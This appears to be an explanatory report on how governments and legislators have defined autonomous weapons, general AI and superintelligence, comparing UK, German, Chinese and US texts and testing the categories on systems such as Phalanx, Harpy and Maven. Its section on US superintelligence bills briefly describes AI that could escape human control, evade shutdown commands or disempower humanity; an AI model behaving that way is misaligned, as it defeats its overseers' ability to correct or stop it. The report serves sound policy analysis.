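In May 2018, a month after the Lords report, the Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming*, a concept note exploring how the armed forces might use new technology, took a more flexible approach. It covers only "narrow AI" and excludes artificial general intelligence, so the vocabulary of the narrow, general and super scale had reached the ministry by then. An annex discusses autonomy separately and finds no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy.

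Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) analyses the annex, which describes three ways of using the word "autonomous". In technical and tactical discussions, even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous. In ethics and law, the word implies agency, and the annex places the official definition in this second category. It says that no machine would have ethical or legal autonomy in the foreseeable future and repeats that Britain does not plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The annex describes a third, relative sense as more useful. This sense concerns how far a system can accomplish a particular task and how to balance its work against direct human control.

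Article 36 called this shift subtle, because the ministry had neither rejected nor replaced its definition. It thought pressure from campaigners and members of Parliament had probably prompted the change, although a defence minister, Mark Lancaster, had officially refused to amend the wording. Article 36 also argued that Britain's statements that it had no plans for such weapons "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on the weapons it might develop.

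Article 36 advised against rushing into a new definition. States at the CCW disagreed about how to draft one, but increasingly agreed that human control was the central issue. Article 36 wanted Britain to specify what people must still do when a force identifies targets and chooses to attack them at a particular place and time. A good specification would restrict weapons whether or not anyone called them autonomous.

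### Altmann's three objections

In 2014, the German defence ministry defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one intended mainly to use deadly force against people alone. Such a weapon perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it, all without human influence. Germany's 2018 statement to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) added self-awareness. In October 2019, the ministry confirmed to Altmann, of the Technical University of Dortmund, that its 2014 definition still applied. He gave written evidence to the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control the following month.

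Altmann objected that the definition left out weapons aimed at objects, even though people may be inside them. It wouldn't cover a drone that hunts crewed armoured vehicles, for example. He also objected to the condition that the system must learn. If a manufacturer trained a target-recognition program but stopped its learning before delivery, the weapon could select targets by itself and still fall outside the definition.

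His last objection was to including self-awareness in the definition. He argued that AI wouldn't achieve it for a long time, so the definition made autonomous weapons, and the problems they cause, seem indefinitely far off. But within five to ten years, armed forces could deploy many weapons that select and attack targets without being self-aware. He thought these were the weapons states most urgently needed to ban.

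Altmann worried mainly that such weapons would start a war by accident. He described two fleets of autonomous weapons monitoring each other at close range during a crisis. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds, so each side has to program its weapons to react almost immediately or risk losing them. In his scenario, one system mistakes a reflection of the sun for a missile's exhaust flame and fires in response, starting a war that neither government wanted. Fast, unsupervised weapons could do this without being able to learn or being aware that they exist, so the German definition would not cover them.

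Altmann found German policy contradictory. In September 2018 the foreign minister, Heiko Maas, asked the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative" to outlaw fully autonomous weapons. Yet Germany wasn't among the 30 states that supported a ban, and Altmann couldn't tell which initiative Maas meant. Germany and France had proposed a legally non-binding political declaration affirming human responsibility and control. An appeal to outlaw "killer robots" also sounds much more ambitious to people who don't know that Germany's definition requires the weapons to be self-aware.

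### Twelve definitions and a thirteenth

Taddeo and Blanchard agreed that definitions like Britain's draw attention to imaginary weapons and away from those that armed forces have or will soon have. They also thought such definitions weaken any ban. By August 2020, 30 states had reportedly endorsed a ban, but without a shared understanding of the term "autonomous weapons", nobody could say which weapons those states wanted to prohibit.

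Taddeo and Blanchard separated autonomy from the absence of control, which several governments had treated as one idea. A machine may be able to do its whole task alone while a supervisor watches and can stop it. Under the French definition, the supervisor's radio link means that the weapon isn't autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard would call it autonomous and ask separately how much control people should keep. This distinction makes it harder for a government to delay discussing rules by saying that fully autonomous weapons don't exist yet, an argument they attributed to Russia.

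Taddeo and Blanchard partly disagreed with Altmann about learning. They criticised ten of the twelve definitions for not mentioning a system's ability to adapt, and praised the French and Chinese texts for including it. A weapon that continues to learn after its legal review can come to differ from the one the lawyers reviewed. The two positions are compatible if learning is a reason for extra scrutiny but not a requirement for counting as an autonomous weapon, and their own definition treats it this way. It requires an autonomous weapon to be able to change its internal states to achieve a goal without another agent's direct intervention. The weapon may also be able to change the rules by which it does so, but this is not required.

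Taddeo and Blanchard's definition doesn't require anyone to judge whether a weapon has a mind, but it may include too much. It covers a system that can "identify, select or attack" a target without intervention. Read literally, the "or" would include a missile that homes in on a target a pilot has already chosen. The definition is also harder to apply than the American one, because an inspector needs access to the software to know how the system's internal states change. Taddeo and Blanchard called their definition "value-neutral", though they quoted a warning from the UN's disarmament research institute that political and strategic motives would drive any discussion of definitions.

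### In defence of a high bar

A demanding definition keeps existing defensive weapons, which few people want to give up, out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Phalanx, a gun system that entered service in the 1980s, has an automatic mode because a crew has no time to respond to an incoming rocket. The ministry argued in 2017 that this lack of time makes it easier to show that using the gun is lawful. A functional definition covers such weapons, as its supporters admit. One witness, in a transcript published by the UK Parliament, accepted that it included air defences on warships and active protection systems on tanks, and that even a mine would count as a very rudimentary autonomous weapon.

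This is a good reason to write exceptions, but not to require human-like understanding. Altmann favoured the Red Cross's functional definition and acknowledged that a ban based on it would need an exception for close-range defences with an automatic mode. In 2017, Norway instead described fully autonomous weapons as ones that search for, identify and attack targets without a human operator, and distinguished them from highly automatic weapons already in use within tight limits of space and time. An inspector can check a gun's range and how long it stays switched on, so Norway could exclude guns like Phalanx without mentioning understanding.

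A definition that requires human-like understanding might also let states agree on a ban before anyone has invested in the weapons, which was one of Human Rights Watch's reasons for acting early. But the ban would help only if it covered the weapons people fear. Human Rights Watch wanted to stop machines from choosing and attacking targets on their own, whether or not the machines understood anything. A ban on self-aware weapons could be in force for decades without preventing any of those attacks.

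The other common defence is that definitions go out of date. The ministry has said this about narrow definitions, and the witness who defended a functional one agreed that wording tied to a particular technology would quickly become redundant. But the British definition was itself tied to a technology that did not exist. The 2011 note reported that most forecasts put the arrival of artificial intelligence, as opposed to "complex and clever automated systems", between five and fifteen years away. That period ended in 2026, and people still disagree about whether the machines they now use every day understand anything. Asking whether a weapon can fire without a further command would stay useful for much longer, and officials could have asked it about Phalanx in the 1980s.

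### Britain stops defining the term

Britain eventually withdrew the 2017 doctrine but did not replace its definition with a functional one. Taddeo and Blanchard noted in 2022 that the UK had adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system without abandoning its own earlier ones. NATO defines it as a system that decides and acts to achieve goals within set parameters, based on what it has learned and "an evolving situational awareness". This is less demanding than understanding a commander's intent, so a weapon could count as autonomous under NATO's definition but not under the 2017 British one.

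By the time of the 2023 Lords inquiry into AI in weapons, the ministry had no operational definition. It said that a definition could go out of date and, according to the UK Parliament's summary, that terms like "autonomous weapon" had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". The ministry may well have been thinking of killer robots in films, but it had also written in its own doctrine for years that autonomous systems would be self-aware.

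Instead of a definition, the government offered the principle of "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In another UK Parliament transcript, the academic Christian Enemark welcomed this as a constructive step by a government that had been "visibly uncomfortable" with the usual term, but said that the principle's meaning had yet to be worked out. Article 36 (2023) likewise asked the government to clarify what the principle required. The principle still provides much of a definition, because it identifies the weapons that need human involvement by their functions.

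Peers returned to the subject in April 2024, two months after the government responded to the committee's report. Lord Browne asked the minister to reconsider adopting an operational definition (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had told the committee that vague terms were damaging cooperation between governments. Taddeo had warned that loose definitions allow unscrupulous states to develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. Earl Attlee was "relaxed" about the ministry's reluctance, because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments (Parallel Parliament). Lord Clement-Jones said that the committee had shown a working definition to be possible, and that the government was still resisting one (Computer Weekly).

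Attlee's concern is reasonable, but it applies even more to the old definition, which excluded developments that people had foreseen. Having no definition excludes nothing, but it means nobody outside the ministry can tell which weapons a promise about autonomous weapons covers.

Germany dropped learning and self-awareness from its definition in 2020, when its foreign ministry described lethal autonomous weapons as those that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". This was an improvement, but the definition may still cover almost no weapons. If a commander decides to launch a drone, a person has taken part in the decision to employ it, even if the drone then picks every target itself. Germany also insisted that armed forces can use AI and autonomy in full compliance with international law, and wanted to keep these technologies conceptually separate from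 the weapons it rejected. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 comparison still listed France's 2016 text and China's 2018 text as those countries' definitions.

### Where the wording came from

The ministry published the British definition in May 2010, nearly five years before Urban's post and more than six before Hintze's article, so it can't have borrowed from either. Even so, the self-aware machine in British doctrine closely resembles the last of Hintze's four types, and a weapon that can do whatever a human pilot can do resembles general AI on Urban's scale. Taddeo and Blanchard's table dates the definition to 2018, which could lead readers to think the ministry had borrowed from Urban or Hintze.

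The German case is slightly less clear. The 2014 draft predates both articles and already included learning, but "self-awareness" appeared only in April 2018, after Hintze's scheme had spread. The dates therefore don't rule out an influence, but there is no evidence of one, and British doctrine had used the word eight years earlier. The term may also have come from the 2014 draft's requirement that a system perceive its own internal state, which a drone does when it measures its fuel or detects a damaged wing. If "self-awareness" meant only this, many existing machines would have it, and Altmann's objection would be much weaker. But Germany called it an ability that a system must "develop", which suggests something more ambitious.

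Older popular ideas about thinking machines may have had some effect on the definition. The 2011 note describes "true artificial intelligence" as a machine with at least a human's capacity to think, and asks whether technology is leading towards "a Terminator-like reality". These passages show that the note was written with such machines in mind, but they don't establish that its definition came from the films. When the note borrows a classification, it acknowledges the source. It reproduces a ten-step American chart of autonomy levels, names the organisations behind it and warns that the chart uses a different definition of autonomy.

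A better explanation is that philosophers commonly connect autonomy with agency and responsibility. The 2018 annex put the official definition in this tradition. The annex appeared eight years after the definition, so it might be a later justification, but the 2011 note raises similar questions, observing that a robot doesn't need to know why it attacks a target and can't take responsibility for the consequences. Someone who thinks that only a responsible agent is autonomous will naturally require a weapon to understand what it is doing before calling it autonomous.

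The wording sounds more military than philosophical. Armies expect good subordinates to grasp what a superior wants to achieve and to find their own way of achieving it. "Understanding higher level intent and direction" could appear in a report on a promising young officer. Under the British statement of 2016, the machine must even know why its commander wants something done. The definition may simply have come from asking what a drone would need in order to replace the officer in the cockpit. This is an inference from the vocabulary, but it would explain the wording without any outside influence.

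The distinction between automated and autonomous systems was also useful to the ministry's lawyers. The 2010 note said there were procedures for legally clearing automated systems, but autonomous ones might be difficult to clear because nobody could reliably predict their actions. If predictability was the real concern, the ministry could have made it the test instead of understanding. Engineers can measure how often a system does something unexpected in trials, but they can't measure understanding that way.

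Strategic interest is the most popular explanation among critics. Watts wrote that defining autonomous weapons had become increasingly politicised, and that different groups define the key terms to suit their perceived interests. Britain had an interest in a definition that no existing weapon met. In June 2013 an MP told the House of Commons that 24 states had just discussed a UN report on lethal robots, and that all but the UK had agreed that more debate was needed (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 17th June 2013* (2013)). The ministry was also conscious of how its words sounded, and its 2011 note recommended saying "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" to the media because "unmanned" could cause confusion about how much control people had.

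In 2011 China's People's Liberation Army defined an autonomous weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which many near-term weapons could do. The definition China gave the CCW in 2018 was far narrower. Altmann listed China among the supporters of a ban, but only on using the weapons. Under the narrower definition, China could support that ban and still develop and use most of the weapons that its own army's definition covered. The two definitions had different authors and purposes, so the difference between them doesn't prove that China narrowed the term deliberately.

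Self-interest is a better explanation for Britain keeping the definition than for Britain adopting it. The ministry wrote it in 2010, in a note that also covered pilots' qualifications and the weight of aircraft. This was two years before Human Rights Watch called for a ban and four years before the CCW took up the subject. Drones were already controversial, and the note cited a newspaper report that a former senior law lord had compared them to cluster bombs and landmines. The ministry therefore had some reason to stress that people were in charge, but it had no treaty to avoid. By 2017 the talks were under way and critics had repeatedly explained what was wrong with the definition, but the ministry reprinted it almost word for word.

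## How have general intelligence and superintelligence been written into law?

In 2018 the US Congress wrote the idea of machines that think like humans into a statute, whereas the British definition of an autonomous weapon was never law. Members of Congress have since written general intelligence and superintelligence into other legislation, or tried to. Several of these texts only tell officials to study future machines, but one would make building them punishable by prison.

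### Five definitions in one act

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces. Section 238 of the act for 2019 deals with how the Pentagon coordinates its work on AI. Subsection (g) gives five definitions, and a system that meets any one of them counts as AI:

| | What counts as AI, in shortened form | Likeness to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data | None |
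| 2 | A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action | The task must call for human-like abilities |
| 3 | A system whose designers meant it to think or behave as people do, with cognitive architectures and neural networks as examples | Explicit |
| 4 | A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task | Indirect, through the word "cognitive" |
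| 5 | A system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting | None |

The third and fifth definitions go back to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Russell and Norvig sorted earlier definitions of AI by whether they concerned thinking or acting, and by whether they measured a machine against people or against an ideal of rationality. That gave four approaches: thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally. The act's third definition combines thinking and acting humanly, and its fifth covers acting rationally. The act has no separate definition for thinking rationally, the tradition of formal logic.

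The wording probably reached Congress through the White House. The 2016 report that Hintze objected to summarised the textbook's four approaches and gave examples of each. Its examples of systems that think like humans were cognitive architectures and neural networks. Its examples of systems that act rationally were software agents and robots that achieve goals through the same abilities, from perception to acting, that the statute lists. The statute doesn't cite a source, but such specific shared wording is hard to explain in any other way.

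The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill of December 2017, had already used much of this language. It also defined narrow AI and artificial general intelligence, describing the latter as a notional future system whose cognitive, emotional and social behaviour would be at least as intelligent as a person's. Section 238 kept most of the general wording but left out both terms.

Likeness to people is a poor legal test. Under the second definition, an assessor has to decide whether a task requires human-like cognition. Many people thought chess did until Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of moves, so anyone could treat a machine's success at a task as evidence that the task never required human-like cognition. The third definition depends on what the designers intended. Engineers who build a neural network to find tanks in photographs may have no interest in human thought,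 yet the act lists neural networks as an example of systems that fit this definition.

The five definitions work better together. Two lawyers who disagree about whether the tank-finder thinks like a human can still agree that it learns from data and so meets the first definition, and they can check this before anyone uses it. But the definitions are so broad that a lawyer who knows something is AI under section 238(g) knows hardly anything about its risks. Even a thermostat that works unattended in unpredictable weather arguably meets the first definition. Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) tried to match the definitions to a ladder of AI levels, and the first definition alone covered levels B through D.

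That breadth does little harm as long as the definition only determines which projects Pentagon officials coordinate. Congress also seems to have expected a better definition, because it told the defence secretary to define AI by 13 August 2019. That November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported that the US government still had no official definition.

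### Texts that order a study

The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, names artificial general intelligence. Section 1535 required the defence secretary to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. A Senate bill from July 2025, listed by LegiPlex (2025), had called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes that December's compromise text, which removed general intelligence from the name but kept it as one of the committee's subjects.

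*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires a committee of 13 named senior officials, including the deputy defence secretary and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, to meet at least every three months. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve general intelligence. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, assess whether rival states are pursuing general intelligence, and plan how commanders will keep the ability to override AI. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the full section.

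Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence", by reference to section 238(g), and "innovation ecosystem", but not artificial general intelligence. One member of the committee could use OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, while another used the ten-domain test that Hendrycks and Bengio helped to develop, and they might disagree about whether a particular model qualified. The term therefore fails the test of agreement as a class, and nobody could check in advance whether a system belongs to it. But nothing in the section depends on whether a system qualifies, because the committee has to study advanced systems either way, and it could compare several definitions.

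The phrase "more advanced than any existing" is a bigger problem for the committee. AI has improved a great deal since December 2025, and the section doesn't specify whether "existing" refers to the day the act became law or the day the committee meets. If it means the day the committee meets, a model leaves the policy's scope as soon as a company finishes building it.

The missing definition could matter more in later acts. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal for the 2027 act that would add an assessment of China's progress towards artificial general intelligence to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Analysts would need a definition to measure that progress, and two agencies with different definitions could give Congress very different accounts of how close China has come. Another proposal would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer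 responsible for addressing threats from general intelligence, though nobody has set the limits of that duty.

Russia's national AI strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019, did describe "universal (strong) artificial intelligence" as a machine that can, like a person, solve various tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. An evaluator can test whether a machine solves tasks and adapts, but no trial will settle whether it thinks, which is the question Searle raised about the original "strong AI". The answer matters little here too, because the strategy's description of strong AI placed no limit on what a developer could build. The strategy called creating such a machine a complex scientific and technical problem and treated it as a matter for research.

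### Texts that would bind developers

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a detailed definition of superintelligence. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has all of three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

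- It can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

The bill's duties on developers would apply to anyone who builds an AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not the system meets this definition. These developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. They could not release the system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence comes up only in the department's own work. Its staff would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become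 superintelligent, and would draw up options for preventing or managing this, "including potential nationalization".

This division is sensible because, before training a model, a company can estimate how much computing power it will use but can't be sure whether the finished model will outperform people at most tasks. Officials studying the future can work with a looser definition. The definition is loose, especially in its third part, where "potentially" and "could plausibly" leave assessors to decide how speculative a danger can be and still count.

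The second bill would make criminal liability depend on the definition of superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines it in two ways. A system qualifies if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. People who violated the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

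The words "match or exceed" in both bills set a much lower threshold than Bostrom's definition. On Urban's scale, a machine that matches people across most tasks is general AI, one step below superintelligence. Press coverage can add to the confusion. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the first definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which would leave out machines that only match people.

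The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is also narrower because it requires autonomous operation. A program that answered every scientific question better than any expert, but never acted by itself, would be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's. It would probably count under Sanders and Casar's first definition, since the summary of that definition doesn't mention autonomy.

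A prosecutor could argue that the ban also covers models people use today, because general-purpose models already do expert work in a broad range of fields. The defence could point to the tasks these models do badly, an unevenness that Mollick called the jagged frontier. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" performance means an average person's or an expert's, or how many tasks make a broad range, so two assessors could easily disagree about an existing system. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what they forbid. The ban applies to development, but the best evidence of what a model can do comes from testing it after training, when the developer may already have committed the offence.

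The second alternative, about disempowering humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear. Sanders told the Associated Press he did not want a machine that could "act independently of human control". Evaluators would have an excellent reason to stop a system if they knew it could overthrow a government, but if they knew only that it matched people at many tasks, they still wouldn't know how dangerous it was. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as whether it gets around shutdown commands or breaks into computers. The summary lists both among the dangerous capabilities that developers would have to remove under the new agency's supervision. A ban on those capabilities would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence.

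### Should a law use these words at all?

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that "AGI" is too vague for policy. They preferred to name particular capabilities, such as expert-level hacking or virology. A government can ask virologists to test whether a model gives dangerous help, and the result doesn't depend on the model's unrelated abilities.

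Yet they kept "superintelligence", which they defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This looks inconsistent, because "vastly" and "nearly all" are no more precise than most definitions of general intelligence. Their choice is easier to defend in a work of strategy than in a statute. They were discussing how states might deter each other from building such a machine, and states can worry about it without agreeing on exactly where superintelligence begins. A regulator deciding whether to issue a licence would need that boundary. If the regulator waited until a system was so far ahead of people that everyone agreed on its class, it might be too late to act.

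Supporters of naming superintelligence in law think legislators have to address the danger before such a system exists. If a law mentioned only the capabilities of present models, officials might have no mandate to prepare for anything worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, praised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's focus on superintelligence. Its review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, approved of even nationalisation being an option, as a sign that the senators were taking the subject seriously.

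A law can name something that doesn't exist yet. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before such weapons had spread. But that ban describes a function, causing permanent blindness, which doctors and engineers understood well, and it didn't require anyone to judge how intelligent a weapon was.

Drafters can also cite superintelligence as the reason for a law but attach the legal duties to something else. A draft bill of March 2026 from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its operative section, however, would stop the construction of new AI data centres. Whatever the policy's merits, inspectors can find a data centre. The September ban lacks this advantage because it prohibits building superintelligence itself.

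### What is in force in December 2026

Section 238(g) still defines AI for the Pentagon's coordination work, and section 1535 adopts that definition by reference. Neither section restricts what a company may build. The steering committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

"Super intelligence" also has an official meaning in the US government. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had asked his social media followers to choose between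 "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the phrase was already a technical term.

The order renames AI but doesn't change which systems are covered. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term covers whatever an existing statute defines as AI, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets that definition, so it now counts as super intelligence in a federal press release, though Urban would class it as narrow AI and it would fall far short of superintelligence under either bill.

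Agencies must use the new words in letters, reports, websites and policy documents as far as the law permits, but statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old ones. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), warned companies that they would have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence. It isn't clear whether he met the deadline. If Congress adopted a definition that covers all AI and later passed a ban like Sanders and Casar's, the law would permit "super intelligence" while making "artificial superintelligence" a crime. Trump has also named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority, according to Stan in *Trump names four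 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

The two superintelligence bills are still proposals and will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027. The defence act for 2027 had got further by mid-October 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version. Representative Harrigan's proposed amendment to the act, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would rewrite the opening of section 238, which sets out the work the five definitions serve.

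## Do the categories fit real systems?

Anyone who bases a rule on a classification of AI will eventually have to sort real systems into its categories. Five military systems are a good test of the popular schemes. The oldest is a gun that entered service in 1980, and the newest is an AI agent built on a 2026 general-purpose model.

### Five systems

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. It can fire 4,500 rounds a minute at a missile and holds 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds. *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer, RTX, describes a later version with control stations where operators can watch and identify a target before the gun fires.

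Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the Israeli manufacturer IAI, describes "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. IAI also advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Crews therefore choose an area and a time, but not necessarily a particular radar.

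The third system is a small Ukrainian drone that a pilot flies by video. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, describes a widely used targeting module called VGI-9. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. Software then steers the drone into the target without any further signal, even if the target is moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link holds, but it often fails because Russian jammers protect valuable equipment. Savage's *Ukraine conflict* cites a Ukrainian deputy minister as saying that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

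Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for finding targets and planning strikes. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images with yellow boxes. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, accounting for time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

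The last system is an AI agent for planning staff, like the one covered in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026). CSIS describes a similar agent inside Maven that takes in what drone sensors have detected and recommends possible next steps. This overlap makes the two systems hard to separate, so in this comparison "Maven" means the software that detects targets and ranks weapons, and "agent" means a program with a general-purpose model at its core.

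The table applies the popular definitions to all five systems. The levels are from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale and apply to the decision to attack. "British" refers to the doctrine of 2010 to 2017.

| System | Narrow, general and super scale | Four types | Loop terms | Level | Automated or autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Narrow | Limited memory | In or on the loop, depending on mode | 5 or 6 | Automated (British); both (US Navy) |
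| Harpy | Narrow | Reactive or limited memory | Out of the loop | 7 or higher | Automated (British); autonomous (manufacturer) |
| Lock-on drone | Narrow | Limited memory | In the loop until lock-on, then on or out | 1 | Automated (British); autonomous (Ukrainian usage) |
| Maven | Narrow, apart from its language model | Limited memory | In the loop | 3 or 4 | Different for each function |
| Agent | Not narrow, and disputed whether general | Limited memory, perhaps theory of mind | Depends on its permissions | Depends on its permissions | Autonomous (Dstl) |

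### Same class, different danger

All three weapons count as narrow AI, but a lawyer would worry about a different risk with each. Phalanx might fire on a friendly aircraft close to the ship. Harpy might attack a radar next to a hospital, on a site that its crew may never have seen. The lock-on drone's pilot might mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

The loop terms separate these weapons better, but they put the drone pilot and the Maven user in the same class, since each orders the attack. The pilot has found one vehicle and looked at it on live video, while the Maven user starts from what software has picked out of data that in 2024 came from 179 sources. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites reports that the Pentagon also uses AI to prioritize targets and to evaluate whether striking them is legal.

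Speed makes the two cases even less alike. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share the work, so each may have much longer per target, but the journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO that the ability to cross-check was eroding. CSIS is more optimistic and thinks Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Its best evidence is a series of exercises in which a targeting team of about 20 matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. An error rate would settle the disagreement, but neither source gives one.

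The schemes also separate things that belong together. A Phalanx crew can change the gun's class by changing its mode. That is reasonable because the mode matters, but it means a reviewer can classify only a mode, not the gun. The lock-on drone can change class in mid-flight. If a jammer cuts the link after lock-on, the human goes from "on" to "out of" the loop, even though the drone is still heading for the tank the pilot chose.

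Even careful analysts struggle to use the terms consistently. CSIS calls Ukraine's practice "human-in-the-loop" because operators can override the machine, but Human Rights Watch would call that "on the loop". Elsewhere in the same study, CSIS describes a drone that has locked on as proceeding "without a human in the loop". Classifying systems by level of autonomy is similarly inconsistent. The drone is at the very bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, because a person makes the whole decision and hands over only its execution, but it would be at step three or four of the British ministry's five.

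An important change in a system may not affect some of its labels. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes long-range drones that analyse live video in the final approach to identify military equipment. If that software chooses which vehicle to hit, the decision has passed from the pilot to the drone, but the drone's AI is still classified as "narrow" and "limited memory".

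The terms "automated" and "autonomous" fit real systems no better. The US Navy's short description of Phalanx uses "automatically" and "autonomously" for nearly the same list of functions. IAI calls Harpy fully autonomous and says it has over 40 years of field experience, while CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. CSIS used a demanding definition, in which a system achieves its goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. Ukraine has no official definition, and people there often call any uncrewed system autonomous.

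### The case for dropping the word "AI"

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, go further and argue that even "military AI" is too broad a class to discuss. They list systems that armed forces use or may soon use and describe the problems of each. A selection shows how little some of these have in common:

| Use | Example | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | Clearview AI's face recognition | Bias and false matches |
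| Listening to radio traffic | Primer's speech analysis | Harmless local expressions that sound suspicious to outsiders |
| Recommending people as targets | Israel's Lavender, which ranks people by the threat they seem to pose | Staff leave the decision about whom to kill to the software |
| Guiding a missile in its final approach | South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile | Reliability |
| Flying whole missions | Boeing's Ghost Bat, an uncrewed "wingman" for fighter pilots | One commander has to keep track of several fast-moving aircraft |
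| Attacking in swarms | Groups of small drones | Drones that lose contact with the rest, and tactics people can't follow |
| Predicting repairs | The US Air Force's PANDA | Aircraft that crash often take their data with them, so the software learns too little about the worst failures |
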